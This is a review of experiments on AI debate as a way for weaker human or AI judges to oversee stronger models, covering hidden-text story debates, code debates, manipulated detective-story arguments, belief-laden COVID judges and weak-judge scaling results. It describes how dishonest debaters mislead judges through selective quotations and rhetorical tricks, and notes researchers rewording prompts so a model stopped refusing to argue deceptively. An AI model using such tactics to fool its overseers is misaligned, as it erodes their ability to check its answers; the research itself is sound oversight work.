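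The 88% doesn't show that a debate is as good as reading the story, although Khan and colleagues give a similar figure, 89%, for people who could read the text. They didn't test those readers themselves but took the figure from the annotators who helped to build QuALITY, and it covers a broader set of hard questions. Khan and colleagues kept only the questions that every annotator with unlimited time had answered correctly, so they expect readers would score above 89% on them. The annotators also chose from four possible answers to each question, while the debate judges chose from two.

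When the strongest AI judge could read the stories itself, it chose the right answer 92.5% of the time. Someone who knew the model was honest would therefore have got more accurate answers by asking it directly than by using debate. Debate is useful when a developer can't assume the model is honest, and the experiment represents this by assigning one of the debaters the wrong answer.

Khan and colleagues also tested whether judges benefit from asking questions. In half of the protocols the judge read a finished transcript, and in the other half the judge could comment or ask for clarification after each round. Judges of debates were equally accurate either way. This surprised the researchers, because a judge who asks questions can direct the debaters to whatever is still unclear. Skill at asking questions apparently made little difference when each debater already had an opponent looking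 for weaknesses.

Judges were more often right when they were more confident. In the debates without questions, 65% of verdicts were given with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those were correct. The rest were still correct about 77% of the time, which fits the researchers' finding that debate judges were generally underconfident. However, Michael and colleagues had found that judges were overconfident in their surest verdicts, so it isn't clear that a developer can always rely on those.

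Selecting persuasive arguments probably does not fully explain the improvement over Michael and colleagues' GPT-4 debates. In an earlier trial, Khan and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 much like the one Michael and colleagues used, without choosing among candidate arguments. Across all their trials with GPT-4 models, judges who read finished transcripts were right in 86% to 92% of debates. Better instructions to the debaters, more practised judges and slightly different questions may all have contributed.

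Large enough differences in debater quality did affect judges' accuracy. Khan and colleagues repeated the experiment with two weaker models, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, collecting 519 more verdicts, and judges were less accurate than in any of the GPT-4 trials. In the main test, the honest debater's poor choice of quotations contributed to 67% of the wrong verdicts in debate, while the judge's inattention contributed to 25%. A stronger honest debater could presumably have prevented many of these mistakes.

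### Why the later debates worked

Parrish and colleagues' debates differed from the successful ones in length, the evidence available to judges, and how little the judges knew. No experiment with human judges has varied these one at a time, so any explanation of the different results has to rest on comparisons between studies.

Length is the most obvious difference from the two-turn debates that had failed, but the evidence that it matters is mixed. Human debates in Michael and colleagues' study were only a little longer, at 2.7 rounds on average. Judges in that study often went wrong by stopping too early, which suggests that a reply is useful. But when Khan and colleagues gave AI judges up to six rounds, the judges did best after one or two. Khan and colleagues also tried arguments of about 100 and 300 words with human judges, and accuracy stayed within the same high range.

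Quotations probably matter more. Only selected extracts had helped Parrish and colleagues' judges, and both later teams built their protocols around quotations that judges knew to be genuine. Of the 16 judges who answered a survey during Khan and colleagues' trials, 81% said they relied mainly on quotations. A judge who can't check anything has little reason to prefer one fluent argument to another, but a genuine quotation is evidence that both debaters have to explain.

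The gap between judge and expert was also larger in the successful experiments. Parrish and colleagues' judges could briefly look through the passage, so they could form their own view and largely ignore the arguments. In the later studies, judges saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. Khan and colleagues similarly note that AI judges can disregard a debate when they already know enough to answer. A judge who starts near 50% accuracy also has more room to improve. Debate may therefore look most useful in experiments where the judge has to rely on it.

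### Non-programmers judging debates about code

Hiding a story from judges creates an artificial gap in knowledge. In 2024, a group at New York University tried to create a real gap in skill by asking people who could not program to judge debates about code. Each judge saw a short function, an input and two possible outputs, and decided which output the function would produce. Judges could use a search engine.

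The judges were non-programmers who could see the whole function but didn't know how to read it. The researchers hoped that if these judges could still reach high accuracy, it would be some evidence that human experts could supervise AI systems that understand things no human does.

Five people who had worked on Khan and colleagues' experiments served as judges in two pilots. Each judge completed two debates and two consultancies per pilot, for 40 sessions across both pilots. The first pilot used fairly easy problems, and its debater, GPT-4 Turbo, could not argue competently for wrong outputs, so the dishonest side was too easy to spot.

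For the second pilot, the group switched to Claude 3 Opus and chose harder problems, like those companies set in job interviews. The model refused to help if its instructions hinted at misleading anyone, so the researchers removed all such language. They also gave each debater a step-by-step record of the function running, and had another copy of the model falsify the dishonest side's record. Both sides still made obvious mistakes, and a judge who sees the honest debater misread the code learns little about whether debate favours the truth.

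The group then abandoned the project in this form. It had wanted dishonest consultants to fool the judges often, so that the experiment would represent an AI system that can exploit a person's ignorance, but judges did too well in consultancy. One of the researchers therefore did not count the pilots as evidence against debate. By the same reasoning, Michael and colleagues' sessions with GPT-4, in which judges caught dishonest consultants 87% of the time, were also a weak test of whether an opponent helps.

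Judges in the pilots visited fewer than one web page per session on average, although they were free to search for explanations of the code. One reader of the results suggested that judges ask both debaters what to look up, since even a very persuasive AI system can't change the content of reliable sources. Non-experts may need this help because knowing what to search for takes some knowledge of the subject.

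Repeating the experiment with current models would avoid some of these problems, because they would make far fewer honest mistakes on short functions. But developers train models to avoid deception, and a model that argues weakly for a wrong answer makes any protocol look good. The group thought a fair test might need a model without that training, such as the ones AI companies sometimes keep for internal use, or further training to make a model argue well for either side.

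### Do verified quotations do the work?

The main objection to the successful experiments is that the judges may have relied on well-chosen, verified quotations instead of weighing the experts' arguments. If so, the results would not carry over to a real expertise gap, where the judge may see all the evidence and still not understand it.

Khan and colleagues' own results support much of this. They had an AI judge decide some debates from only the arguments and others from only the quotations. The judge was least accurate with arguments alone and most accurate with quotations alone. Adding arguments to the quotations made it less accurate because the dishonest side had more opportunity to mislead. The researchers acknowledge that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story that made the wrong answer true.

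The human judges' mistakes also suggest that debate works less well when the text doesn't directly settle the question. In 26% of the debates that judges got wrong, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations. In 14%, reaching it required a large inference beyond the text. Khan and colleagues do not report how common such questions were among the debates judges got right, so these figures don't prove that debate works worse on them. But a question about motive or tone in a story is probably closer to expert judgement than a question that one sentence can settle is.

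Debate also has a weaker record when the judge can see everything the debaters can. Khan and colleagues had Claude 2 judge debates between copies of GPT-4, a stronger model, on general-knowledge exam questions. Claude 2 did no better than when it answered alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes later results as mixed, with null effects especially common when the judge has the same information as the debaters.

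However, consultants could quote the story too, so quotations cannot explain why debate beat consultancy. In Michael and colleagues' study, judges were right more often in debate, even though human debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average and human consultants revealed 5.8%. Judges could rely on verified quotations being genuine, but a dishonest consultant could choose ones that supported the wrong answer and leave out those that contradicted it. In debate, the opponent had a reason to supply the missing quotations.

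Many subjects also have some equivalent of a quotation. Khan and colleagues suggest that debaters could cite trusted sources, run simulations in mathematics or point to experimental data in physics. In a debate about code, they could run the program. For the student reading an ECG, software could confirm a quotation from a cardiology textbook that pericarditis usually raises the ST segment in nearly every lead, and the student could then count the leads where it is raised.

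This works only when the student can check the decisive fact, and the student cannot check the shape of the segment. In QuALITY, the judge could read an ordinary English sentence and understand what it implied about the story. Specialist evidence often takes a specialist to interpret, and some of what an AI system has learned may not appear in any single source. Khan and colleagues recognise this problem, and also say it is unclear how well their approach would work if debaters had to draw on a large body of published research.

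The best evidence that people can benefit from debate when there is no hidden text comes from Carro and colleagues. Their judges' accuracy on unfamiliar science and technology questions rose from 41% to 58% after debates but did not improve after consultancy. These judges were wrong more than four times in ten, compared with about one time in eight for Khan and colleagues' judges. The comparison is rough because the two groups answered different questions and had different amounts of practice. It is consistent with debate helping people who really don't know a subject, but helping more when the missing knowledge fits into a few quotations.

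These experiments also differ from real oversight in their choice of judges. Michael and colleagues' judges had no strong opinion about the stories before the debate, whereas a doctor may have a firm view of a diagnosis. *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025) does test debate on people who already hold mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 and climate change. The judges in the successful hidden-text experiments were also unusually good at the task. One group consisted largely of competitive debaters, and the other had passed a selection process and practised for weeks. They represent overseers who lack information but reason well, so their results may be too optimistic for a pool that also includes people who lack both information and reasoning skill.

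It is also possible that nobody has yet seen a really strong dishonest debater. Michael and colleagues warn that their human debaters may have given up too easily or missed strategies that would have beaten the honest side. Khan and colleagues used models whose training encouraged honesty, and say it is unclear whether debate would work on a deceptive model. In their tests with AI judges, selecting for persuasiveness helped the honest side more. But this only meant choosing among arguments the model already produced, which is much weaker than training a model over many debates to win.

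All of these experiments used free-form debate, in which the debaters write ordinary prose and the judge reads the whole exchange. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) also examines this format. In the stricter protocol that Irving and colleagues proposed, the judge rules only on a leaf question. High accuracy in free-form debates does not show that people would answer leaf questions reliably, or that an honest debater could find the flaw in an obfuscated argument. Irving considers the oversight experiments since the original debate paper too underpowered to detect the problem of obfuscated arguments. In Khan and colleagues' debates, the two sides had 900 words between them to argue about one short story, which leaves little room to hide a mistake among hundreds of sound steps.

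## Does greater expertise make someone a better judge of a debate?

Judges in Michael and colleagues' study differed widely in accuracy, although they all had the same access to the stories. A developer that could predict who will judge well could recruit those people or give their verdicts more weight. Subject knowledge is the obvious predictor to test, but a brief search turned up no study that showed the same AI debates to novices and credentialed experts. Researchers have instead looked at debating experience, familiarity with the type of problem, confidence and prior belief.

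### Detective stories with one side manipulated

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) used four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one AI system accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Each system spoke three times, to set out the facts, make its accusation and reply. The systems could interpret the evidence as they liked but could not invent any. Judges read the debate but not the story.

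The researchers then rewrote one side's accusation and reply in one of four ways, leaving the opponent's words unchanged:

- For anchoring, the side kept returning to the facts in its opening statement and built its later reasoning around them.
- For verbosity, it used more words and added a supporting reason.
- For fallacy oversight, it relied on a common fallacy, such as a straw man or a false dilemma.
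- For jargon, it used legal or forensic-sounding terms that added nothing to the argument.

The researchers applied each of the four manipulations to the truthful side and to the dishonest side, in two versions each. With one unmanipulated debate for each of the four stories, that made 4 × (1 + 4 × 2 × 2) = 68 debates. Four hundred people recruited online each judged one debate, with a small bonus for a right answer. The researchers excluded 31 people for reading implausibly fast or failing to recall what had happened, which left 369.

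Liu and colleagues fitted the model logit P(*Y* = 1) = α + β*X*, where *Y* is 1 if the judge sided with the first speaker, and *X* is 1 if the first speaker used a manipulation, −1 if the second speaker did, and 0 if neither did. Under their estimates (α = 0.448, β = 0.366), judges side with the first speaker 69.3% of the time when that speaker uses a manipulation and 52.0% when the opponent does. Half of that difference, 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), is the average advantage of using a manipulation. The estimates for the separate manipulations ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, but with about 75 judges for each, none was statistically significant alone.

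In the raw figures, the effect of manipulation differs more between the two speakers than the model implies. Judges sided with the first speaker in 71% of unmanipulated debates, in 67% when the first speaker used a manipulation, and in 50% when the second speaker did. The manipulations seem to have helped the second speaker a great deal and the first speaker not at all, though only 72 judges saw an unmanipulated debate.

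Liu and colleagues also kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the manipulated side and none away from it. Because of this filter, the 8.6 points don't measure the effect of jargon or wordiness in general. But training a debater to win would also favour whatever persuades the judge, so the filtered debates may be more relevant to oversight than unfiltered ones.

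### Experience, confidence and spotting the trick

Participants reported their experience of judging debates and taking part in them, their knowledge of detective stories and puzzles, and their familiarity with biases and rhetoric. None of these predicted better verdicts. Judges who knew detective stories well were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those who knew them little. But the researchers compared four kinds of experience with two outcomes, and even if experience made no difference, eight independent comparisons would produce at least one gap this unlikely about a third of the time. The result is therefore weak evidence that mystery fans judge worse, though it makes it unlikely that they judge much better.

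Judges who were more familiar with the particular bias in a debate were no more or less likely to follow it (odds ratio 1.00, 95% interval 0.87 to 1.14). If that ratio is for one point on the seven-point familiarity scale, as its narrow interval suggests, the most familiar judges could still have had anywhere from half to double the least familiar judges' odds of following the bias. The study didn't detect any protection from familiarity, but it can't rule out a moderate amount.

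Confidence was no better as a guide. The 107 judges who rated their confidence at six or seven out of seven were right less than half the time, so a developer would have gained nothing by keeping only their verdicts. Each extra point of confidence raised the odds of siding with the manipulator by 19%, although this trend only just reached statistical significance.

Recognising the manipulation seemed to help judges resist it. After giving their verdicts, 30% of judges in manipulated debates correctly named the side that had argued in a biased way. They had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. However, they were only about as accurate as the others about the culprit (52% against 51%). The manipulator was telling the truth in half the debates, so a judge who marks down every manipulative argument will reject true conclusions as well as false ones. Some judges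 may also have rejected a side first and called it biased afterwards.

These results are weak evidence about how a real expert would perform. Participants reported their own experience with debates, but nobody tested their skill at judging them. Even real experience with debates would not include knowledge of the case, and a judge who can't read the story has no way to find out what a debater left out. Across all the debates, judges were right about 52% of the time, barely better than chance, so there was very little successful judging for any trait to predict.

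Accuracy depended more on which story a judge got than on anything the judge reported. Among judges who explained their verdicts, it ranged from 72% on one story to 29% on another. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, but each story had a fixed speaking order, and the truthful side went first in the two stories that judges found easiest. With only four stories, nobody can separate the effect of speaking order from the effect of the story's difficulty.

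The judges' explanations give a better idea of what skill at this task might be. In a story about a stolen necklace, 34 judges relied on physical evidence, such as heel marks, and 29 of them were right. Of the 16 who relied on something else, four were right. Many of the 12 who were wrong had fixed on a colonel's large pockets, a good place to hide a necklace. But in a story about a missing quarterback, judges who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest. The skill might therefore be knowing which clue settles a particular case, which is closer to a cardiologist's knowledge of ECGs than to general experience of arguments.

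### Judges who already have a view

The detective stories gave judges no reason to favour either suspect beforehand. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose a subject on which people already have firm opinions. From 650 survey respondents, they selected 34 with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. Each judge decided whether claims were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. They gave an answer and a confidence level before and after three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o. The AI systems could cite both reliable sources and misinformation, and the judges could not consult the sources themselves.

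| Judges and protocol | Right before | Right after | Gave up a right answer | Corrected a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream, debate | 64.2% | 71.1% | 8.6% | 15.5% |
| Mainstream, consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% | 22.9% | 15.4% |
| Sceptical, debate | 62.0% | 69.0% | 10.6% | 17.6% |
| Sceptical, consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% | 14.9% | 19.9% |

(All figures are shares of sessions.)

Debate improved the accuracy of both mainstream judges and sceptics by about seven percentage points. Rahman and colleagues report that it helped mainstream judges most, by 15.2 points, but that figure is the gap between their accuracy after debate and after consultancy, and about half of it comes from consultancy making them less accurate. For sceptics the gap was 4.7 points. Both that gap and the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance.

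Having an opponent mainly helped mainstream judges keep answers they already had right. These judges corrected wrong answers equally often in debate and consultancy, but abandoned right ones almost three times as often in consultancy. When a consultant argued against their correct answer, mainstream judges abandoned it 60% of the time, compared with 39% for sceptics, who had been no better informed at the start.

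Debate also improved calibration, measured by the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a judge's stated probability and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and a judge who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges' scores improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy. Judges remained overconfident in both protocols, particularly when they were more than 80% sure.

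The comparison between protocols was not randomised. All 68 judges did consultancy first, and the researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained themselves well. Practice and selection may therefore account for some of debate's advantage. The gain from before to after each debate doesn't depend on this comparison, though it comes from the more thoughtful judges. The version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS adds claims about climate change and reports that debate outperformed consultancy by 4 to 10 points.

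In a second study, Rahman and colleagues replaced the human judges with AI judges. They gave GPT-4o the age, politics, education and COVID-19 beliefs of each human participant and told it to judge as that person would. When the debaters also knew these details, the AI judges were right in 78.5% of debates, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona. This is odd because a persona supplies beliefs but no medical knowledge.

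The personas also did not make the model judge much like the people it was imitating. In debates, GPT-4o agreed with the human judge 66% of the time with a persona and 68% without one. Two judges who are right 78% and 70% of the time and make unrelated mistakes would agree about 61% of the time. The higher accuracy may be useful, but a developer could not rely on such a model to predict how a sceptic would vote. There is even less reason to think that a model told to act as a cardiologist would vote as cardiologists do.

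### Why a firm belief can look like expertise

Judges with more expertise are more likely to start with the right view, but how much evidence it takes to change their minds depends on how strongly they hold that view. Experts often hold their views firmly, too. When a cardiologist dismisses a debater's argument, an observer can't tell from the verdict alone whether the cardiologist recognised an error or was just defending a first impression.

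Suppose three judges each see 100 debates about ECGs. Before the debates, a cardiologist is 90% sure of each answer and is right in 90 cases. An overconfident amateur is also 90% sure but is right in only 60. A student is 60% sure and is also right in 60. Each debate shifts a judge's odds by a factor of four towards whichever side argued better. That isn't enough to reverse odds of nine to one, so the cardiologist and the amateur never change their minds and finish with 90 and 60 right answers. The student's odds are only 1.5 to one, so the student always sides with the better argument. If the honest side argues better in 80 debates, the student finishes with 80 right answers, fewer than the cardiologist, but if it argues better in 95, the student gets 95 right and beats the cardiologist.

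An experiment that sorted these judges by confidence would group the cardiologist with the amateur. Rahman and colleagues sorted people by which side they were on, but this was almost unrelated to their knowledge of specific claims. Before the debates, mainstream judges were right 64% of the time and sceptics 62%. For example, someone who believes that masks work may wrongly reject the true claim that cloth masks work less well.

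Carro and colleagues likewise divided their judges by whether they held a true or false general belief about each topic, such as whether supersonic aircraft had ever existed. The topics were unfamiliar to most people, so many of the judges with a true belief may have guessed correctly.

Rahman and colleagues' results suggest that firm beliefs make debate less useful to people who are wrong. Judges who began at least 70% sure of a wrong answer corrected it in 33% of debates, while those who began less than 40% sure did so in 62%, although few judges began that unsure. Carro and colleagues also found that judges who started with less confidence gained more from debate. If specialists are as firm as the judges who began at least 70% sure, debate will usually fail to correct them when they are wrong.

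### Checking premises

The main reason to expect experts to judge better is that they can check the debaters' claims themselves. Suppose a dishonest debater says that pericarditis never raises the ST segment in more than two or three leads. A cardiologist knows at once that this is false, but a student has to hope that the opponent will object, and then has to decide whom to believe.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) offers some indirect support for this. It reanalyses the sandwiching experiment in which people with a chatbot had outperformed both the chatbot and people working alone. On the exam questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot were less likely to be right, though this may be because harder questions led to longer conversations. Recchia and colleagues suspect that participants often answered from their own knowledge when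 they had it and otherwise accepted what the chatbot told them. People can outperform a model this way without being good at questioning it, as long as they can answer some questions that it gets wrong, but this advantage shrinks as models improve.

Looking things up may not adequately replace this knowledge. In another experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people researched GPT-4's answers online and became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong.

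The opposing view is that experts can check claims only in a narrow area but remain confident outside it. A cardiologist can check a statement about ST segments but may be no better than other doctors at spotting a flaw in the statistics of a drug trial. A dishonest debater could steer the dispute toward those statistics, and the cardiologist may still feel like the expert. Liu and colleagues cite research showing that even trained court judges are prone to anchoring, hindsight bias and errors in statistical reasoning. Their own debates also show that a debater can mislead without stating anything false. Both sides had to stick to the facts of the story, so the manipulations relied on emphasis and inference, and a judge who checked every premise would have found nothing wrong.

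The evidence is mixed on whether confident verdicts are more reliable. Carro and colleagues found that they were after a debate, but the detective study did not. Judges in the detective study were close to chance overall, so there was little real success for their confidence to reflect.

Both views are probably right about different arguments. Subject knowledge should help a judge catch a false statement in their field, but it should help much less against a misleading selection of true ones. The existing studies give developers good reason not to choose judges by their self-reported experience or by how confident they sound. They don't show that real expertise is useless, because none of them measured it. Khan and colleagues' AI judges that could read the story had better access to the evidence, which is different from expertise. Medical trials that compare trainees with specialists mostly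 give them advice from a single AI system rather than asking them to judge a debate.

Researchers could test this directly by showing the same ECG debates to medical students and cardiologists. In half of the debates, the dishonest side would say something false about cardiology, and in the other half it would use only true facts, selected to mislead. If experts do better because they check premises, their advantage should be larger in the debates with false claims. The researchers would also need each judge's answer before the debate, since cardiologists already read ECGs more accurately and could outscore the students without learning anything from the debaters. To have a good chance of detecting a difference between 70% and 80% accuracy, they would need about 290 independent verdicts from each group.

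## How capable must a judge be before debate helps?

Researchers can test debate at many levels of skill by using AI models as judges, whereas comparing medical students with cardiologists would test only two. They have used this method to find out whether a judge can know too little, or too much, for debate to be useful.

### AI models as stand-ins for human judges

Researchers vary the expertise gap by keeping the same strong debater and changing the judge, then compare each judge's accuracy with and without debate. They can also show a new judge transcripts of old debates, so that only the judge changes. Expertise is hard to isolate in human judges, since a student and a cardiologist also differ in age, confidence and much else.

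The main weakness of the method is that a weak model makes different mistakes from a human novice. It may have trained on more cardiology than any student will ever read, yet it can fail at simple arithmetic. Some of its failures have no human counterpart. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, one small judge got stuck repeating itself so often that the researchers discarded its results. After they simplified another judge's instructions, it gave 13% of its debate verdicts in a form their software couldn't read.

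General ability is also an imperfect guide to judging ability. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) compares AI models with human annotators at scoring debate speeches. Two small models, Qwen-7B and Qwen-14B, agreed with people more closely than the much stronger GPT-4o did, though this doesn't show that their scores were more accurate.

Finally, training may prepare models poorly for judging debates. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) suspect that developers train models mostly to answer questions directly, which leaves them unfamiliar with the task. When they told judges to reason step by step before the verdict, accuracy stayed the same or fell. They suggest that weak judges then relied on their own reasoning and ignored better reasoning from the debaters. A protocol that fails with weak AI judges may therefore still work with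 human judges, as it did in the study by Carro and colleagues.

### Four judges and nine tasks

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind used Gemini Pro 1.5 as the debater and four models as judges. Gemma 7B was the weakest judge, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 were roughly equal, and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself was the strongest. All four are now far behind current models, but the study established a pattern that later researchers have tried to explain.

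The researchers drew 128 questions from each of nine datasets and reduced each question to two possible answers. In three datasets, only the debaters could read an article containing the answer. In five others, covering general knowledge, graduate science, school mathematics, logic and common misconceptions, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The ninth contained questions about images.

Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task. This is a fairly easy comparison to win, as the researchers acknowledge, because the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. It's more informative to compare debate with the judge answering alone:

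| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, article hidden | Debate compared with answering alone, same information |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | no better | worse |
| GPT-3.5 | better | slightly better |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | better | no clear difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | better | worse |

When judges had the same information as the debaters, debate helped only GPT-3.5, one of the two judges of intermediate strength. Kenton and colleagues think Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, could not learn anything from the debates, while Gemini Pro 1.5, the strongest, had nothing to learn from copies of itself. This would make debate useful for judges of intermediate strength, but the evidence is thin. The gain for GPT-3.5 was small (*p* = 0.037), and Gemini Pro 1.0, the other intermediate judge, showed no significant gain.

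The researchers also analysed cases in which the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. On questions without hidden information, that answer was right 84% of the time. Judges believed the consultant about equally often whether it was right or wrong, so training on their verdicts could reinforce its mistakes. When the consultant faced an opponent, judges were somewhat worse at accepting right answers but much better at rejecting wrong ones.

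### Adding a critic

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied newer models in a protocol with three roles. The answerer writes a solution and defends it. The critic, a second copy of the same model, reads the solution and decides whether to agree or disagree. A weaker judge then sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, and marks the solution correct or incorrect. In the consultancy version, the answerer defends its solution without a critic. Neither version requires a model to argue for an answer it considers wrong.

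The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems, 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2 and more than 700 hard mathematics problems. In the logic puzzles, the solver must infer a rule from example grids and produce exactly the right new grid. All the tasks have known answers, so the researchers could check every verdict.

Judges were scored by macro-F1 instead of accuracy, because most solutions were correct and a judge could look accurate by accepting everything. For the verdict "correct", F1 is 2*TP*/(2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*), where *TP* is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, *FP* the number of wrong ones it accepts, and *FN* the number of correct ones it rejects. Macro-F1 is the average of this score and the equivalent score for "incorrect". Suppose 60 of 100 solutions are correct and a judge accepts all of them. The judge is 60% accurate, but its F1 is 0.75 for "correct" and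 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is 0.375.

The table shows macro-F1 multiplied by 100.

| Task | Debater and judge | Solution alone | Consultancy | Solution and critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
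| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

Debate beat consultancy in five of the eight pairings: both judges on logic, the strongest judge on code and the two strongest on maths. But consultancy often made maths judges worse by persuading them to accept wrong solutions. The gpt-oss judge did as well with the solution alone as with a debate, so debate only spared that judge the harm consultancy did. Compared with the solution alone, debate improved results by about five points or more in four pairings and made the weakest maths judge five points worse.

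Almost all the benefit came from the first critique. In the logic and code pairings where debate helped, judges gave the same verdict with and without the later rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. Having a second answerer independently write and defend its own solution did not provide the same benefit. On code, this made no significant difference to the stronger Qwen judge's score and lowered the weaker one's by nearly six points.

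### The critic must be better than the judge

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the judge is above a capability threshold and the critic is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. The threshold can't be a fixed level of problem-solving ability. Debate greatly improved Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts on logic puzzles, though the model could solve only 12.5% of them itself. It did not improve gpt-oss-20B's verdicts on programming problems, 59% of which that model could solve.

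The critic's advantage predicted these results better. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* compared the critic's macro-F1 with the judge's when the judge saw only the solution. In the three pairings on logic and code where debate worked, the critic scored clearly higher than the judge, and judges who saw its critique scored within three points of the critic. In the two where debate failed, the critic scored slightly lower than the judge or less than one point higher.

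Whether debate helped depended on whether the critic could check solutions better than the judge could. It wasn't enough for the critic to be better at checking solutions than at producing them. Models that solved 60% to 74% of problems reached 76% to 91% when checking, including in the pairings where debate failed.

The researchers add that the judge must treat a critique as a claim to check. They reviewed a sample of correct verdicts and recorded whether the judge had worked through the problem itself. The three judges who gained from debate did so at least 88% of the time in both full debate and consultancy. The rate fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debate for gpt-oss-20B, and from 67% to 53% for Qwen3-4B. These two judges often just summarised what the critic had said.

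But working through the problem did not reliably protect judges from bad critiques. On code, the stronger Qwen judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it labels correctly, was 87.5% when the critic was right and 46.6% when the critic was wrong. The critic tends to be wrong on harder problems, which explains some of the drop. But Elasky and colleagues think judges were probably often just approving the critic's opinion.

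The code results are also weaker evidence for a minimum level of ability than their summary suggests. A failed pairing can show that a judge is too weak to benefit only if the critic has something useful to offer, and neither failed pairing on code had such a critic. The judge gpt-oss-20B was already about as good as its critic, so if anything it was too strong for that critic to help.

Julian Michael, whose own experiments used debaters assigned to opposing answers, objected that this protocol helps a grader but isn't really adversarial debate. A critic that gives its honest view doesn't test whether a weak judge can resist deception. Michael also worried that macro-F1 might favour debate because debate makes judges accept fewer answers. The researchers replied that debate also improved ordinary accuracy, by 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points in the same five pairings. Their results therefore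 don't depend on the scoring rule, but Michael's first objection still stands.

### Changing only the judge

The best evidence about the gap between judge and critic comes from a further test on the code problems. The researchers kept every solution and argument from the debates between copies of Qwen3.5-122B but replaced the 35B judge with another copy of the 122B model.

| Judge | Solution alone | Consultancy | Solution and critique | Full debate |
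|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 80.1 | 80.5 | 84.7 | 83.7 |

The advantage of debate over consultancy fell from 14 points to about three because the better judge needed less help, not because debate became less accurate. With a critique, the better judge scored no higher than the weaker one, which suggests that the critic's ability limits the score in this protocol.

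Part of debate's original advantage over consultancy came from instructing the judge to distrust the answerer's defence and look for counterexamples, which often led the 35B judge to reject correct solutions. With simpler instructions, the advantage was 7.3 points for the 35B judge and 1.9 for the 122B judge, and the second figure could be due to chance. The advantage was still smaller for the stronger judge, but the weaker judge's advantage was also smaller than it had been with the original instructions.

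### Oversight as a contest between ratings

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game that either the overseer or the system being overseen wins. They give each player an Elo rating, the kind used in chess. If the overseer's rating in a particular game is *E*<sub>G</sub> and the other player's is *E*<sub>H</sub>, the overseer's chance of winning is

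*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*<sub>H</sub> − *E*<sub>G</sub>)/400)).

An overseer wins 50% of the time when the ratings are equal, 36% when 100 points behind, and 9% when 400 points behind.

These ratings measure skill at one game. To relate them to general ability, the researchers use a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They assume that skill at the game is flat below some level of general ability *g*₁, rises in a straight line up to *g*₂, and then stays flat. Between *g*₁ and *g*₂, the game rating is *E*₁ + α(*g* − *g*₁), where *E*₁ is the lowest rating and α is the number of rating points gained per point of general ability. Players below *g*₁ are too weak to play at all, like a toddler at chess, while players above *g*₂ have mastered the game, as people can with noughts and crosses.

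In debate, the overseer is the judge, who wins by giving the right verdict. Judges with higher general ratings did better on most of the datasets tested, while the debaters' ratings barely changed with their ability. Engels and colleagues expected the debaters' result, since better debaters help both the honest and the dishonest side.

When the gap in general ability is 400 points, debate has an estimated 51.7% chance of success. At much larger gaps, the estimate settles at about 50%, the same as a coin flip. These estimates already allow for help from intermediate overseers, where each system that passes its check becomes the overseer of a stronger one.

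Debate still had the best success rate of the four games at 400 points. The other three, which included finding hidden flaws in code and catching a liar in a group, had rates between 9.4% and 13.5%. But a judge guessing at random wins half of all debates and almost none of the other games, so these numbers don't show that debate is the safest method.

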